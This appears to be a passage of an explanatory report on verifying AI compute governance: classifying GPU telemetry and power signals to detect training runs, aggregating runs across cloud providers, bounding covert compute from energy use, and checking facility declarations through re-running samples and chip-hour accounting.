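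2. **Collect examples.** The provider runs or simulates known jobs on each combination and stores the readings with a label for the kind of job. Providers with similar hardware could pool their examples.
3. **Set the tests.** These may be fixed limits, such as a minimum number of chips, or a *classifier*, a program that learns from the labelled examples to sort new jobs. The provider tries them out on the examples it has collected.
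4. **Check each large customer.** The provider verifies the customer's identity and asks what the hardware is for. It then classifies the work automatically, compares the result with the customer's answer, and investigates further if the classifier is unsure.

A provider can rule out more customers with arithmetic before anyone runs a classifier. Suppose a customer has rented 10,000 H100s for 30 days. Even at full speed for 8-bit numbers, the chips could have done only 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the customer can't have reached 10^26 on them. After 90 days the limit is 1.5 × 10^26, and billing records alone can no longer rule the customer out. The provider can then check the chips' own counters. If these show that the chips did only 30% of the operations they could have done, the total falls to 4.6 × 10^25 and the provider can rule the customer out again.

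A lower threshold makes this filter much less useful. The same 10,000 chips could reach the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours, and 100 chips could reach it in two months. Under such a treaty, the provider would have to classify the work of almost every serious AI customer.

Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that providers could probably recognise large pre-training and inference jobs. Classifiers trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing centre at MIT had reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs. But the evidence was limited because researchers in this field had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers' work would vary more. Heim and colleagues also warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high, given the possible consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a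 regulator.

### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari have since run a test aimed directly at the question a monitor would ask, which is whether a chip is being used for training. They took nine readings from each chip once a second:

- how busy the processor was
- how busy its memory was
- how much memory was in use
- power draw
- temperature
- the processor's clock speed
- the memory's clock speed
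- data sent to the host computer
- data received from it

Nvidia chips have reported all nine readings for several generations, and collecting them does not measurably slow the job. A more detailed method, which uses a debugging tool to read counters inside the chip, makes jobs take 13 to 54 times as long. None of the nine readings gives access to the customer's code, data or model weights.

The researchers collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop graphics chip to the B200 data-centre chip. They count 162 distinct workloads, although their breakdown by category adds up to 149. Of the runs, 867 were training, including 421 that the researchers had disguised, and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips.

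They then cut the readings into overlapping windows, mostly 30 seconds long, and calculated 166 statistics for each one. These included each reading's average, how much it varied, and how closely it resembled its value a few seconds earlier. They classified the windows with a *random forest*, a set of 400 decision trees. Each tree puts a window through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether memory use is rising faster than some amount, and the forest combines the trees' answers. To test it fairly, they put all the windows from each run together in either the training data or the test data.

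| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy over all the runs, disguised ones included | 98.21% |
| Detection rate (recall) | 98.90% |
| False-alarm rate | 3.06% |
| Accuracy on an ordinary workload absent from the training data | 97.6% on average |
| Accuracy on a chip model absent from the training data, ordinary work | 99.4% or better |
| Detection of disguised training on several chips, type of disguise not seen before | 99.6% or better |
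| Detection of the hardest disguised training, type of disguise not seen before | 43–87% |

The choice of classifier matters little, since the accuracy of a different method based on decision trees was less than 0.1 percentage points lower. Long observation windows are also unnecessary, since accuracy was still 98.15% with windows of five seconds.

A classifier trained on eight chip models worked on a ninth without adjustment, which is useful because the chips in data centres change every year or two. The training data had to be varied, however. Classifiers trained on a single consumer chip were often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips.

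The 3.06% false-alarm rate is per half-minute window, not per customer. A long job produces thousands of windows, so a provider could ignore a few stray alarms. Ignoring stray alarms wouldn't help with a permitted job that resembles training, because it would keep setting off the alarm for as long as it ran. How much trouble this causes depends on how many permitted jobs the monitor covers.

### Why training leaves a mark

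Training processes each piece of text in two passes. In the *forward pass*, the model produces its output, as it does in inference. In the *backward pass*, an algorithm works back through the network to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, which is why the rule of thumb for training is six operations per weight for every token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Training on a text therefore takes about three times as much computation as running inference on it, and Rahman and Tajdari conclude that it takes about three times as much energy.

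An operator can spread this energy over a longer period or train less, but can't update the weights in the usual way without the backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari expect energy-based signs to become more important as other signs get easier to hide.

A monitor can't easily use the threefold difference because it doesn't know how much text a chip has processed, and a chip serving three times as many requests could use just as much energy as one training. A single snapshot isn't enough either. On one H100 model, the researchers tried 286 setups that involved no training and measured how much calculation the chip did for each unit of data it moved to or from memory. In 101 of them (35%), this ratio was within the range for training.

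The classifier therefore relies heavily on how the readings change over time. It first uses all the statistics to separate AI work from everything else. It then uses patterns, such as repeated rises and falls in power, rather than absolute levels to separate training from inference. This makes it less likely to mistake a powerful chip for a busy one. One reading a second is too slow to follow the roughly one-second cycle of calculation and data exchange in a large run, so the classifier probably misses some of the clearest evidence.

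Training on several chips was easier to detect than training on one. Rahman and Tajdari think the regular exchanges between chips leave extra traces in each chip's readings. This helps monitors, because every run large enough to matter uses many chips.

### How far the result can be trusted

Detection rates were lowest, at 43–87%, against a simulated evader who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. After the researchers added examples of a particular disguise to the training data, the classifier detected it every time. A provider should therefore keep its classifier confidential, update it often, and not assume that the average result will hold against a well-informed opponent.

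All the results assume that the readings are genuine. If an ordinary cloud customer rents the chips, the provider controls the underlying system and can take the readings itself. If the customer rents bare metal or the developer owns the data centre, the party under suspicion controls the software that reports them. Rahman and Tajdari say that a monitor would then need three protections:

- a source of readings that the operator can't alter
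- a secret key in the hardware to sign the readings, so that nobody can replace them on the way to the monitor
- a check that the monitoring program itself is the approved one

These protections would have to be part of the chip or its built-in software, and the experiment tested none of them. Researchers are looking for methods that don't need them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes measuring how a chip's timing and memory behave under set tasks. This can indicate that the chip is doing real work even if the monitor trusts neither the chip nor its host computer. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, use an external probe, which avoids relying on the chip's own readings, since an operator could forge or replay them.

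Scale is the other main uncertainty. The researchers never used more than eight chips at once, in a single server. The 60,000-chip run described earlier would need 7,500 such servers. The researchers expect training to remain distinctive at that size because the servers have to communicate so much. This is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from their data. The test runs were also short, averaging less than three minutes each, with all 1,404 taking about 65 hours in total. The largest model they trained had 70 billion weights.

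The choice of permitted work may be a more serious weakness. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test inference for many users at once, which is how companies run popular chatbots and probably the main innocent explanation for a large, busy cluster. They also tested no chips from Google, Amazon or Huawei. Until someone repeats the experiment on real customer traffic and other makers' chips, its false-alarm rate is a poor guide to the rate a large provider would see.

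Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not reveal the size of a run. A monitor could use it to learn that each of 60,000 chips is training, but not whether they are training one model or thousands. To determine that, the provider would have to combine the result with its records of the network and of traffic between servers.

### Adding up a run across providers

A provider can fairly easily connect the parts of a run split across its own sites. If a developer splits the run among several providers to stay below the threshold at each, someone has to combine the providers' records.

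In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose that providers check their customers' identities and report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using a code in place of each customer's name. Their detection method then has two stages.

In the sorting stage, the provider records three figures for each job: the total FLOP the hardware could have done, the rate in FLOP/s, and the speed of the links between servers. If the customer declares that the job is training, or all three figures exceed set limits, the job counts as "training". If only one or two exceed the limits, it counts as "potentially training". If none do, the provider can ignore the job. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a sorting limit of 10^24 FLOP, because many small jobs can add up to a large one.

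In the adding stage, the central body looks at all of a customer's jobs that might be training. It adds together jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. Three successive jobs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP at three providers would come to 1.2 × 10^26, so the body would inspect the customer. It would also inspect a customer whose jobs had a high enough combined rate, whatever the total so far. This second test could warn the body long before the customer reached the threshold.

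Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job can only add activity to it, so the job will still exceed the limits. They have not tested the method on real or simulated records, and some of the assumptions look weak. They would set the rate limit so low that a frontier run below it would take three to four years. A run of 10^26 FLOP spread over three years averages about 10^18 FLOP/s, the top speed of only about 1,060 H100s. A company serving chatbot users from 2,000 H100s would be due for inspection from its first day.

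The paper accepts such false alarms on the grounds that only a few companies can pay for frontier training and fewer than ten providers can host it. But the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents would fill about 19,000 clusters of that size, and dozens of smaller cloud companies now own some of them. A reliable classifier based on chip readings would reduce false alarms, because providers could remove inference jobs before anyone added up the totals. Rahman and Tajdari also note that the totals will be wrong if customers can pass off training as something else at each provider.

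The sums also depend on the identity checks. If one developer rents chips through five companies and nobody discovers that they share an owner, its jobs will appear under five codes. The method compares jobs by the data they exchange, but only within each customer's list. Governments would also have to agree on who receives the reports. Seferis and Fist regard this as the main obstacle, since the US, the EU and China would all need to take part.

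They identify one technical case in which the method would fail, training whose parts need to exchange almost no data. The 2023 and 2024 experiments they cite on training with infrequent exchanges used only four servers with eight chips each, and nobody knew whether the approach would work for frontier models. If it does, they think monitors may need verification built into the chips.

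## Recognising training from power measurements

A monitor that can't trust a developer's chip readings can instead clamp its own sealed power meter to a cable, without seeing any code or data. Meters close to the chips give more detail, but the monitor needs many more of them. In one experiment, a probe on a single chip separated training from other work with 97% accuracy. A single meter for a whole building could probably detect most large training runs from the regular rise and fall in their power use, though researchers have shown this only in simulations. Neither kind of meter gives a good estimate of how much computing took place.

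### A probe on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the cables that supply one Nvidia H200. Current in a cable creates a magnetic field, and the coil responds to changes in that field. They recorded 930 five-second traces, taking about 10 million readings a second. Of these, 680 came from running inference and three versions of fine-tuning on each of 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. The other 250 came from 25 non-AI conditions, such as sorting numbers, copying memory and sitting idle.

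Their classifier, like Rahman and Tajdari's, is a random forest that first separates AI from other work and then training from inference. It uses 30 statistics, mostly about how much of the variation in current is fast and how much is slow. None depends on how much current the chip draws overall. The 97% accuracy was measured on language models absent from its training data. Always guessing "training" would have scored 55%.

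Training stands out mainly because of the *optimiser update*, a step that inference lacks, in which the chip changes the weights after the forward and backward passes. The speed of the chip's memory probably limits this step, so the processor does less and the current dips briefly. The probe can be slower than the one in the experiment, since accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second.

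Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded training under four disguises, which cut its speed by 28% to 69%. They tested each disguise on a classifier trained on only the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the hardest one 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule that checks for the dip raised detection of the hardest one to at least 98%. But they wrote the rule to catch that disguise, so the 98% is little evidence of how well the classifier would detect a new one.

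The experiment used only one chip. Its inference recordings covered only the reading of prompts, not the writing of answers, so they leave out much of what a chatbot does. Covering the 60,000-chip run described earlier would take 60,000 probes, unless the monitor checked a random sample of the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp expect a regulator to need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses the same kind of probe but compares the current with recordings of the work the operator has declared.

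### Why a training run has a rhythm

A meter on a row of racks or on a building's main supply would be easier to install. Kimpson and colleagues expect such meters to take about 10 readings a second, a millionth as many as the probe. That is too slow to pick out an optimiser update on one chip, but fast enough to show thousands of chips pausing together.

The chips' power falls whenever they stop calculating to exchange results, and rises when the next calculation begins. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for AI racks, reports that an H100's power drops by about 80% within milliseconds. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models data-centre power and assumes a smaller drop of around 30%, with a cycle of about one second.

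A *power spectrum* shows how much of a signal's variation occurs at each frequency, measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. A steady one-second cycle produces a narrow peak at 1 Hz, which engineers call a *line*. Serving a chatbot normally doesn't produce a line, because requests arrive at irregular times and the server regroups them at every step, which spreads the variation over many frequencies.

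Some evidence suggests that the rhythm reaches the electricity grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes a year-long record from the American utility Dominion in which data-centre demand rose and fell about once every two and a half seconds (0.40 Hz). Engineers at first mistook this for a fault in the grid's stability. Cheerla links such swings to AI training, but a rhythm at that frequency does not prove that training is taking place.

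The line's frequency also changes during a run. Every training step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent for anything from tens of seconds to hours. A test that looks for a line at one fixed frequency can therefore easily miss a run. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, such a test detected 98% of runs with a steady frequency, but only 59% when the frequency typically wandered by 0.1 Hz and 23% when it wandered by 0.4 Hz.

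### Following the line

Kimpson and colleagues follow a moving line with a *Viterbi tracker*, a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers also use to follow faint signals that change frequency.

1. The tracker cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames. Each lasts 16 seconds and starts 8 seconds after the one before.
2. In each frame, it measures the strength of the signal at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, spaced 0.0625 Hz apart.
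3. It divides each strength by the median strength in that frame and takes the natural logarithm. The result is the *contrast*. A contrast of 2 means that the signal is about seven times as strong as the median.
4. It then looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. Every move of 0.0625 Hz between frames costs one point:

score = (sum of contrasts − number of moves) / number of frames

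If the best path scores above about 0.91, the tracker reports training. The invented example below has three frames and three frequencies.

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Score for staying at this frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9375 Hz | 2.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.73 |
| 1.0000 Hz | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.83 |
| 1.0625 Hz | −0.1 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.73 |

No single frequency reaches 0.91. But the values along a path that moves down one row from each frame to the next add up to 2.1 + 1.9 + 2.0 = 6.0. Subtracting 2 points for the two moves and dividing by the three frames gives a score of 4.0 / 3 = 1.33, so the tracker would report training.

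Inference also produces high contrasts, but at scattered frequencies. A jump from 0.5 to 1.0 Hz loses eight points, which is usually more than it gains. An example inference recording from Kimpson and colleagues scored 0.73.

### Detection rates in simulation

Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data centre in which one large job used 90% of the AI power, while four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The large job was either training or inference that the operator had declared. The alarm was set so that 1% of the inference recordings triggered it. At that setting, the tracker detected at least 96% of the training runs, even when the frequency wandered far more than in the examples above. In a separate test, it still detected every run when the large job's share of the power fell to 20%.

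The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second was just as bad, because one reading then covers both the high and the low part of the cycle. An ordinary billing meter would therefore be too slow. Cheerla notes that some grid instruments report 30 or 60 times a second, which would be fast enough. An electricity company might already hold suitable records for some large sites.

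A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous use. There are 288 five-minute windows in a day, so an innocent site would set off about three alarms daily. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues combine the evidence from successive windows. They compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated innocent windows, and *p* is the share of simulated windows that scored at least as high. Each window then contributes a factor of 1/(2√p), and the monitor raises the alarm when the product of the factors passes 1,000.

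A window with a *p* of 1%, meaning that only 1% of innocent windows would look at least as suspicious, contributes a factor of 5. Five such windows in a row multiply to 3,125, which would trigger the alarm after 25 minutes. A typical innocent window has a *p* of 50% and a factor of about 0.7, which shrinks the product. The target is a false alarm in 0.1% of innocent day-long runs. In 2,000 simulated innocent days, the test gave three false alarms, or 0.15%, which is consistent with that target.

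The tracker was also tested against eight ways of disguising training, at various strengths, and detected at least 95% of the windows in 43 of the 46 cases. The strongest disguise found, a variant of one of these eight, hid training in 73% of windows. The combined test caught 44% of runs disguised this way within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. More time would not help much with the other 13%, because for nearly all of them the evidence did not grow on average.

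In a test with a small model of 30 million weights, this disguise increased the compute needed to reach the same loss by 93%. At that rate, the 90-day run would take about 174 days on the same chips, giving the monitor almost three more months to find it by other means. Nobody knows whether the increase would be similar for a frontier model.

### How far to trust a building's meter

Every power trace in this study was simulated. Ko and Zhu based the training simulation on published measurements but could not test it quantitatively because companies keep facility measurements private. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference simulation themselves and haven't checked it against real recordings. The alarm threshold depends on the inference simulation, so real chatbot traffic could produce more false alarms than the results suggest. The 96% is best read as a prediction, and testing it would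 require one outside meter on one real training cluster.

The tracker may also miss some real runs because their power cycles are too slow. It searches for cycles lasting between 0.6 and 3.3 seconds, but *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large H100 jobs whose power swings repeated every one to tens of seconds. Kimpson and colleagues say longer frames could extend the search to slower cycles. They haven't tested this, and they haven't tested the tracker on training in which the chips don't work in step.

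Other periodic work sets off the detector too. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that were not training, and three different classifiers labelled each of them as training at least 97% of the time. The loads included:

- a repeating calculation unrelated to AI
- a power controller switching up and down
- inference requests arriving at regular intervals
- a job that went through every step of training but discarded the result

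Better analysis of the same readings can't distinguish the last load from training, because the job draws power exactly as training does. The regular inference requests are a more practical worry, because an honest company might produce a similar cycle by running a large batch of test questions through a model or keeping a group of servers busy reading prompts. The monitor could list the known rhythms of each site's equipment, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for their instruments, but would need access to the hardware to do so.

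The meter's position also matters, because operators have good reasons to smooth their power, and a meter at the grid connection might then show no one-second cycle. According to Cheerla, the utility Southern Company caps a site's power swings at 10 megawatts for frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz. A training cluster that drew 200 megawatts and dropped by 30% during each exchange would swing by 60 megawatts, so its operator would have to smooth the load. The *EasyRider* power supply does this inside the rack with batteries and other components, which give the grid tens of seconds to adjust to a drop that happens within milliseconds at the chips.

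Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter between the smoothing equipment and the chips. The monitor could also put a meter on the batteries, since they have to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the racks, either option would require many more meters.

Backup power is another reason to put the meter inside the site. In July 2024, an electrical fault in Northern Virginia caused data centres to move about 1,500 megawatts of load to backup supplies, and that load stayed off the grid for hours. A grid-side meter would have missed any training that continued during that time.

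### How much undeclared computing could go unnoticed

Even a correct detection doesn't show how large a training run is. A permitted fine-tuning job also produces a line, and the tracker can't identify which job produced it. Adding up the energy used might help, because every calculation uses some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) test this idea in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* They assume that the operator has declared a job and that the monitor has confirmed by other means that it ran, then ask how much more computing the chip could have done without its total energy looking too high.

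The energy a chip uses is the number of operations times the energy per operation, plus overhead such as leakage and idle parts. A monitor can't simply divide the energy used by a fixed figure to get the number of operations, because the energy per operation varies with the size of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, none of which a power meter shows. The researchers measured this range on Nvidia A100 chips, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

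| Quantity | Measured value |
|---|---|
| Energy per declared 16-bit operation | 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules |
| Uncertainty in the overhead | 41.2 watts |
| Lowest energy per undeclared operation | 0.51 picojoules |

To avoid accusing honest operators, the monitor has to allow for the top of the range, 2.19. If the declared job used only 1.10, each of its operations leaves 1.09 picojoules unexplained, enough for about two undeclared operations at 0.51 each. The uncertain overhead leaves a little more. Let *h* be the share of the chip's 16-bit capacity that the declared job uses. An A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the undeclared work that the energy reading allows, as a share of the same capacity, is:

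energy limit = h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 41.2 W / (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) ≈ 2.14h + 0.26

The undeclared work must also fit into the time the declared job leaves free. An A100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so this second limit is 2 × (1 − h). The bound is the lower of the two limits.

| Share of capacity the declared job uses | Energy limit | Time limit | Bound |
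|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An energy reading alone rules out very little undeclared work. In the worst case, when the declared job uses about 42% of the chip, the monitor cannot rule out undeclared work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in the whole period at its top 16-bit speed.

The bound is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that the declared work, the undeclared work and the overhead all used as little energy as possible at the same time, which may be impossible on a real chip. The researchers also demonstrated a case on an A100, where they ran undeclared work equal to 41% of capacity while keeping the total energy within what an honest run could have used. The true worst case therefore lies between 41% and 116%.

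More information would narrow the bound considerably. Each row of the next table keeps the assumptions in the rows above it.

| What the monitor knows or assumes | Most undeclared work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and that the declared job used 16-bit numbers | 116% |
| The energy the declared job needs, from re-running it | 34% |
| Undeclared work needs as much energy as typical language-model calculations | 7.1% |
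| The chip was active throughout, so its overhead was less uncertain | 5.9% |

The step from 116% to 34% is the hardest to achieve. Re-running the job helps only if the monitor knows how fast the operator's chip was running, because speed and voltage change together and a higher voltage uses more energy per operation. No method for checking the speed is ready. Without one, Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the bound would stay at about 100%. The last two rows depend on assumptions about what a cheating operator would run, which the monitor can't confirm from the meter.

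A monitor concerned only with training could assume that any hidden work uses 16-bit arithmetic, which needs more energy and runs more slowly than 8-bit arithmetic. Kimpson and colleagues think this would very probably be true of hidden frontier training on these chips. The assumption lowers the bound from 116% to 66%, or from 34% to 23% if the monitor can also re-run the declared job under known conditions.

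These figures come from laboratory readings of the energy counters built into A100s, which are a generation older than the H100. An outside meter would also record cooling and losses in the power supply, which would add to the uncertainty. Nobody has worked out the bound for a whole facility, where the operator also chooses how to spread the work over thousands of chips. If the lowest figure did carry over, 5.9% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could still perform 10^26 operations in about 11 days at top speed.

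## Checking a facility's work against its declaration

A detector that recognises training is of little use at a site where the operator is allowed to train, because it would keep flagging permitted work. If the operator has declared what its chips will do, the monitor can instead check whether they are doing that work and nothing else. Permitted training can then continue, and the monitor investigates anything undeclared. Researchers have proposed checking declarations by re-running samples of the declared work, adding up the chip-hours it should have taken, and comparing the chips' electric current with earlier recordings. All of these methods are still proposals or laboratory experiments.

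Checking against a declaration should also make training harder to hide. Classifiers fitted to examples of training lost accuracy on some disguises that those examples did not include. Kimpson points out that hidden training would have to look like the particular work the operator declared, which is harder than not looking like training. An alarm is less informative, though, because it shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be a forbidden run or an engineer's harmless test.

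### What a declaration contains

Baker and colleagues propose that AI companies and cloud providers declare the large clusters they own and what they use them for. They define a large cluster as one with thousands of AI chips, but leave the exact threshold to policymakers. The table lists what a monitor would need for the checks researchers have proposed.

| Item declared | What the monitor can do with it |
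|---|---|
| Clusters owned, with the number and location of the chips | Count the chips and look for missing ones |
| Jobs, with the chips and hours each one used | Check that the hours add up |
| Training code, settings and the random seed that fixes the starting weights | Repeat part of the training |
| Training data, in the order the model processed it | Repeat part of the training; look for restricted data, such as virus genomes |
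| Copies of the weights saved during training | Start a repeat from the middle of the run |
| Prompts and answers | Repeat a sample of the inference |
| Every kind of routine work, including idling | Record how it looks on a meter |

The allocation shares that the AI Futures Project proposes publishing would contain much less information. They would give totals for each kind of work, but not the details an outsider would need to repeat a job.

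A developer's weights, data and code are among its most valuable secrets, so Baker and colleagues would let the monitor examine them only on secure equipment that releases little more than a verdict. Before the examination, the operator can hand over *hashes*, short codes calculated from the files. Nobody can work out a file from its hash, but if the operator later changes the file, it will no longer match the hash.

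An operator can cheat in four ways: lie about a job, leave out a job, leave out a whole cluster, or truthfully declare a forbidden job and hope nobody notices that it lacked approval. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate problems and argue that a monitoring regime is about as strong as its weakest check, because a cheat has to beat only one. They also suggest giving each check a stricter limit than the rule's, perhaps half of it, because small gaps in two checks could together allow a full violation.

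### Re-running samples of the declared training

A large model is too big for one chip's memory, so each chip in a training run holds part of the weights. These are millions or billions of numbers, and they change at every step. Another run is extremely unlikely to produce the same numbers, so a copy of them works like a fingerprint. In 2023, Shavit proposed using these fingerprints as follows.

1. **Save snapshots.** At random times, about once every ten days on average, the chip's built-in software briefly pauses it and copies the weights in its memory. The operator keeps the copy. The chip keeps a hash of it, or sends the hash to a server that the monitor trusts.
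2. **Keep a transcript.** The operator records the settings and data for each training run, and saves the full weights at regular intervals. These saved copies are called *checkpoints*. The operator gives the monitor hashes of the whole record.
3. **Inspect some chips.** Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the logged hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. **Re-run segments.** For each snapshot, the operator has to produce a transcript of the training that led to it. The monitor chooses some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one and repeats the training on the recorded data. The result should be very close to the later checkpoint. It won't match exactly, because tiny differences in how the hardware calculates build up.
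5. **Apply the rule.** If the transcript holds up, the monitor can use it to calculate the run's total FLOP, examine the data and test the model.

The re-running would happen on a *trusted cluster*, a small group of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to outside networks.

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip, since one snapshot from a forbidden run is enough. The number they need to inspect in each monitoring period is *s*:

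s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)] × (T_m / T)

q = [H / (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × T_m))

Here *p* is the chance of detection that the monitor wants, *T* is the length of the run in days, and *T_m* is the length of the monitoring period. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run is *q*. To calculate *q*, Shavit starts with the smallest number of chips that could do *H* FLOP in *T* days, at *a* FLOP per chip per day, and divides it by *C*, the number of chips the company owns. The last bracket is the chance that a chip in the run saved at least one snapshot during the monitoring period, if it saves an average of *f* a day.

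Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and puts 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP into a forbidden run over a year. At 10^15 FLOP/s, each chip can do 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the run needs at least 4,030 chips, or 4.03% of the fleet. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will save at least one in a 30-day period. That makes *q*, the share of the fleet holding evidence, about 3.8%. If inspectors examine five chips a month, or 60 over the year, the chance that none of them holds evidence is 0.962^60, or about 10%, so the inspectors have about a 90% chance of catching the run.

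Sixty inspections a year is very few for such a large fleet, but the number rises quickly as the threshold falls. Catching a run of 10^24 FLOP at the same company would require inspecting about 7,600 chips a year. Shavit also estimated that catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take 232,000 inspections a year, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The ten million chips are equivalent to 30 million H100s, about 50% more than the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted.

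The example covers only the part of a run after it reaches the limit. An earlier snapshot proves nothing, because the operator could still have stopped legally. The 90% is also the chance of catching the run within a month of its end, which is too late to stop it. Inspectors who want to interrupt a run have to set *H* at a fraction of the legal limit. If they set it at a quarter, they could expect to have evidence by about the halfway point, but they would have to inspect chips at four times the rate.

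The transcript is the least reliable part of the scheme. An operator could try to invent a false one that leads to the same weights. In 2023 Shavit knew of no method that was both efficient and provably hard to fool, and researchers had already found ways to fool the original re-running procedure. Baker and colleagues describe further tests, such as checking that the starting weights and the order of the data are truly random, or that the model has memorized its most recent data as well as expected. These have had only limited experimental testing. Random ordering also doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it goes, as in much reinforcement learning.

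Shavit's scheme would also have to exempt some chips from monitoring. The same hardware runs climate models and other work that leaves no weights to check, and Shavit saw no straightforward way for a chip to detect which kind of work it was running. The guarantee would therefore cover only the chips that the operator opened to monitoring.

### Adding up the chip-hours

Confirming that a declared job took place does not rule out other jobs on the same cluster. Baker and colleagues address this with *compute accounting*, in which the monitor compares the chip-hours available (one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour) with those the declared jobs account for. If the declared jobs account for nearly all of them, too few are left for a forbidden run.

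The total is fairly easy to measure, for instance with sealed electricity meters on the servers and cameras to deter tampering. It is harder to know how many hours a declared job should have taken. Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to find out:

- The monitor can assume that the operator ran the job efficiently and calculate the time from the number of operations.
- It can estimate the total number of operations from the chips' power use, although the energy tests on A100 chips left a very wide margin.
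- It can count the hours in which the power or network readings match those expected from the declared job.

For the calculation based on efficiency, the formula is:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

A cluster of 60,000 H100s provides 129.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. At 10^15 FLOP/s, each chip could do at most 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. Suppose the monitor has confirmed that the declared jobs used 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and assumes 50% utilisation, which Baker and colleagues say is already common in training. The declared jobs then account for about 117 million chip-hours, or 90% of the total. The remaining 13 million could have been used for a run of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than twice the EU's threshold but well below 10^26.

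The table gives the largest run that would fit into the unexplained share over 90 days at 50% utilisation, for this cluster and for OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

| Unexplained share of chip-hours | 60,000 H100s | 1.74 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 5% | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1% | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

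To rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI would have had to explain about 98.5% of its chip-hours. These figures are upper limits, because unexplained hours scattered over thousands of chips would be much less useful for training than the same number on one block of linked chips. The monitor should therefore also look at when and where the unexplained hours occurred.

Honest operators may find it hard to explain that much. Suppose the operator of the 60,000 chips declared everything but achieved only 40% utilisation. Its declared work would come to 1.87 × 10^26 FLOP. If the monitor assumed 50% utilisation, that work would account for only 80% of the chip-hours, and the operator would appear to have had room for an undeclared run of 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Assuming 40% for everyone would be fairer to this operator, but an operator that reached 50% could then use a fifth of its time for undeclared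 work without the monitor knowing.

Baker and colleagues would base the assumed utilisation on what similar jobs have achieved in practice, and would offer slower operators technical help. This seems workable for a large pre-training run, since many companies have done similar ones. It is less convincing for a mixture of experiments and customer traffic, because utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work, the hardware and the code. Baker and colleagues accept that external measurements are imprecise and suit rules under which a small amount of undeclared computing isn't a major concern.

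*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking data traffic instead. The monitor would hash and time-stamp everything entering or leaving the data centre, and the operator would later have to show that its declared jobs account for that traffic. The monitor would need equipment only at the data centre's outside connection, whereas Baker and colleagues say that tapping all the traffic between the chips would require changes to the hardware around them. But a training run exchanges little data with the outside while under way, so the clearest evidence might appear only when someone moved the finished model out.

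### Comparing the current with recordings of declared work

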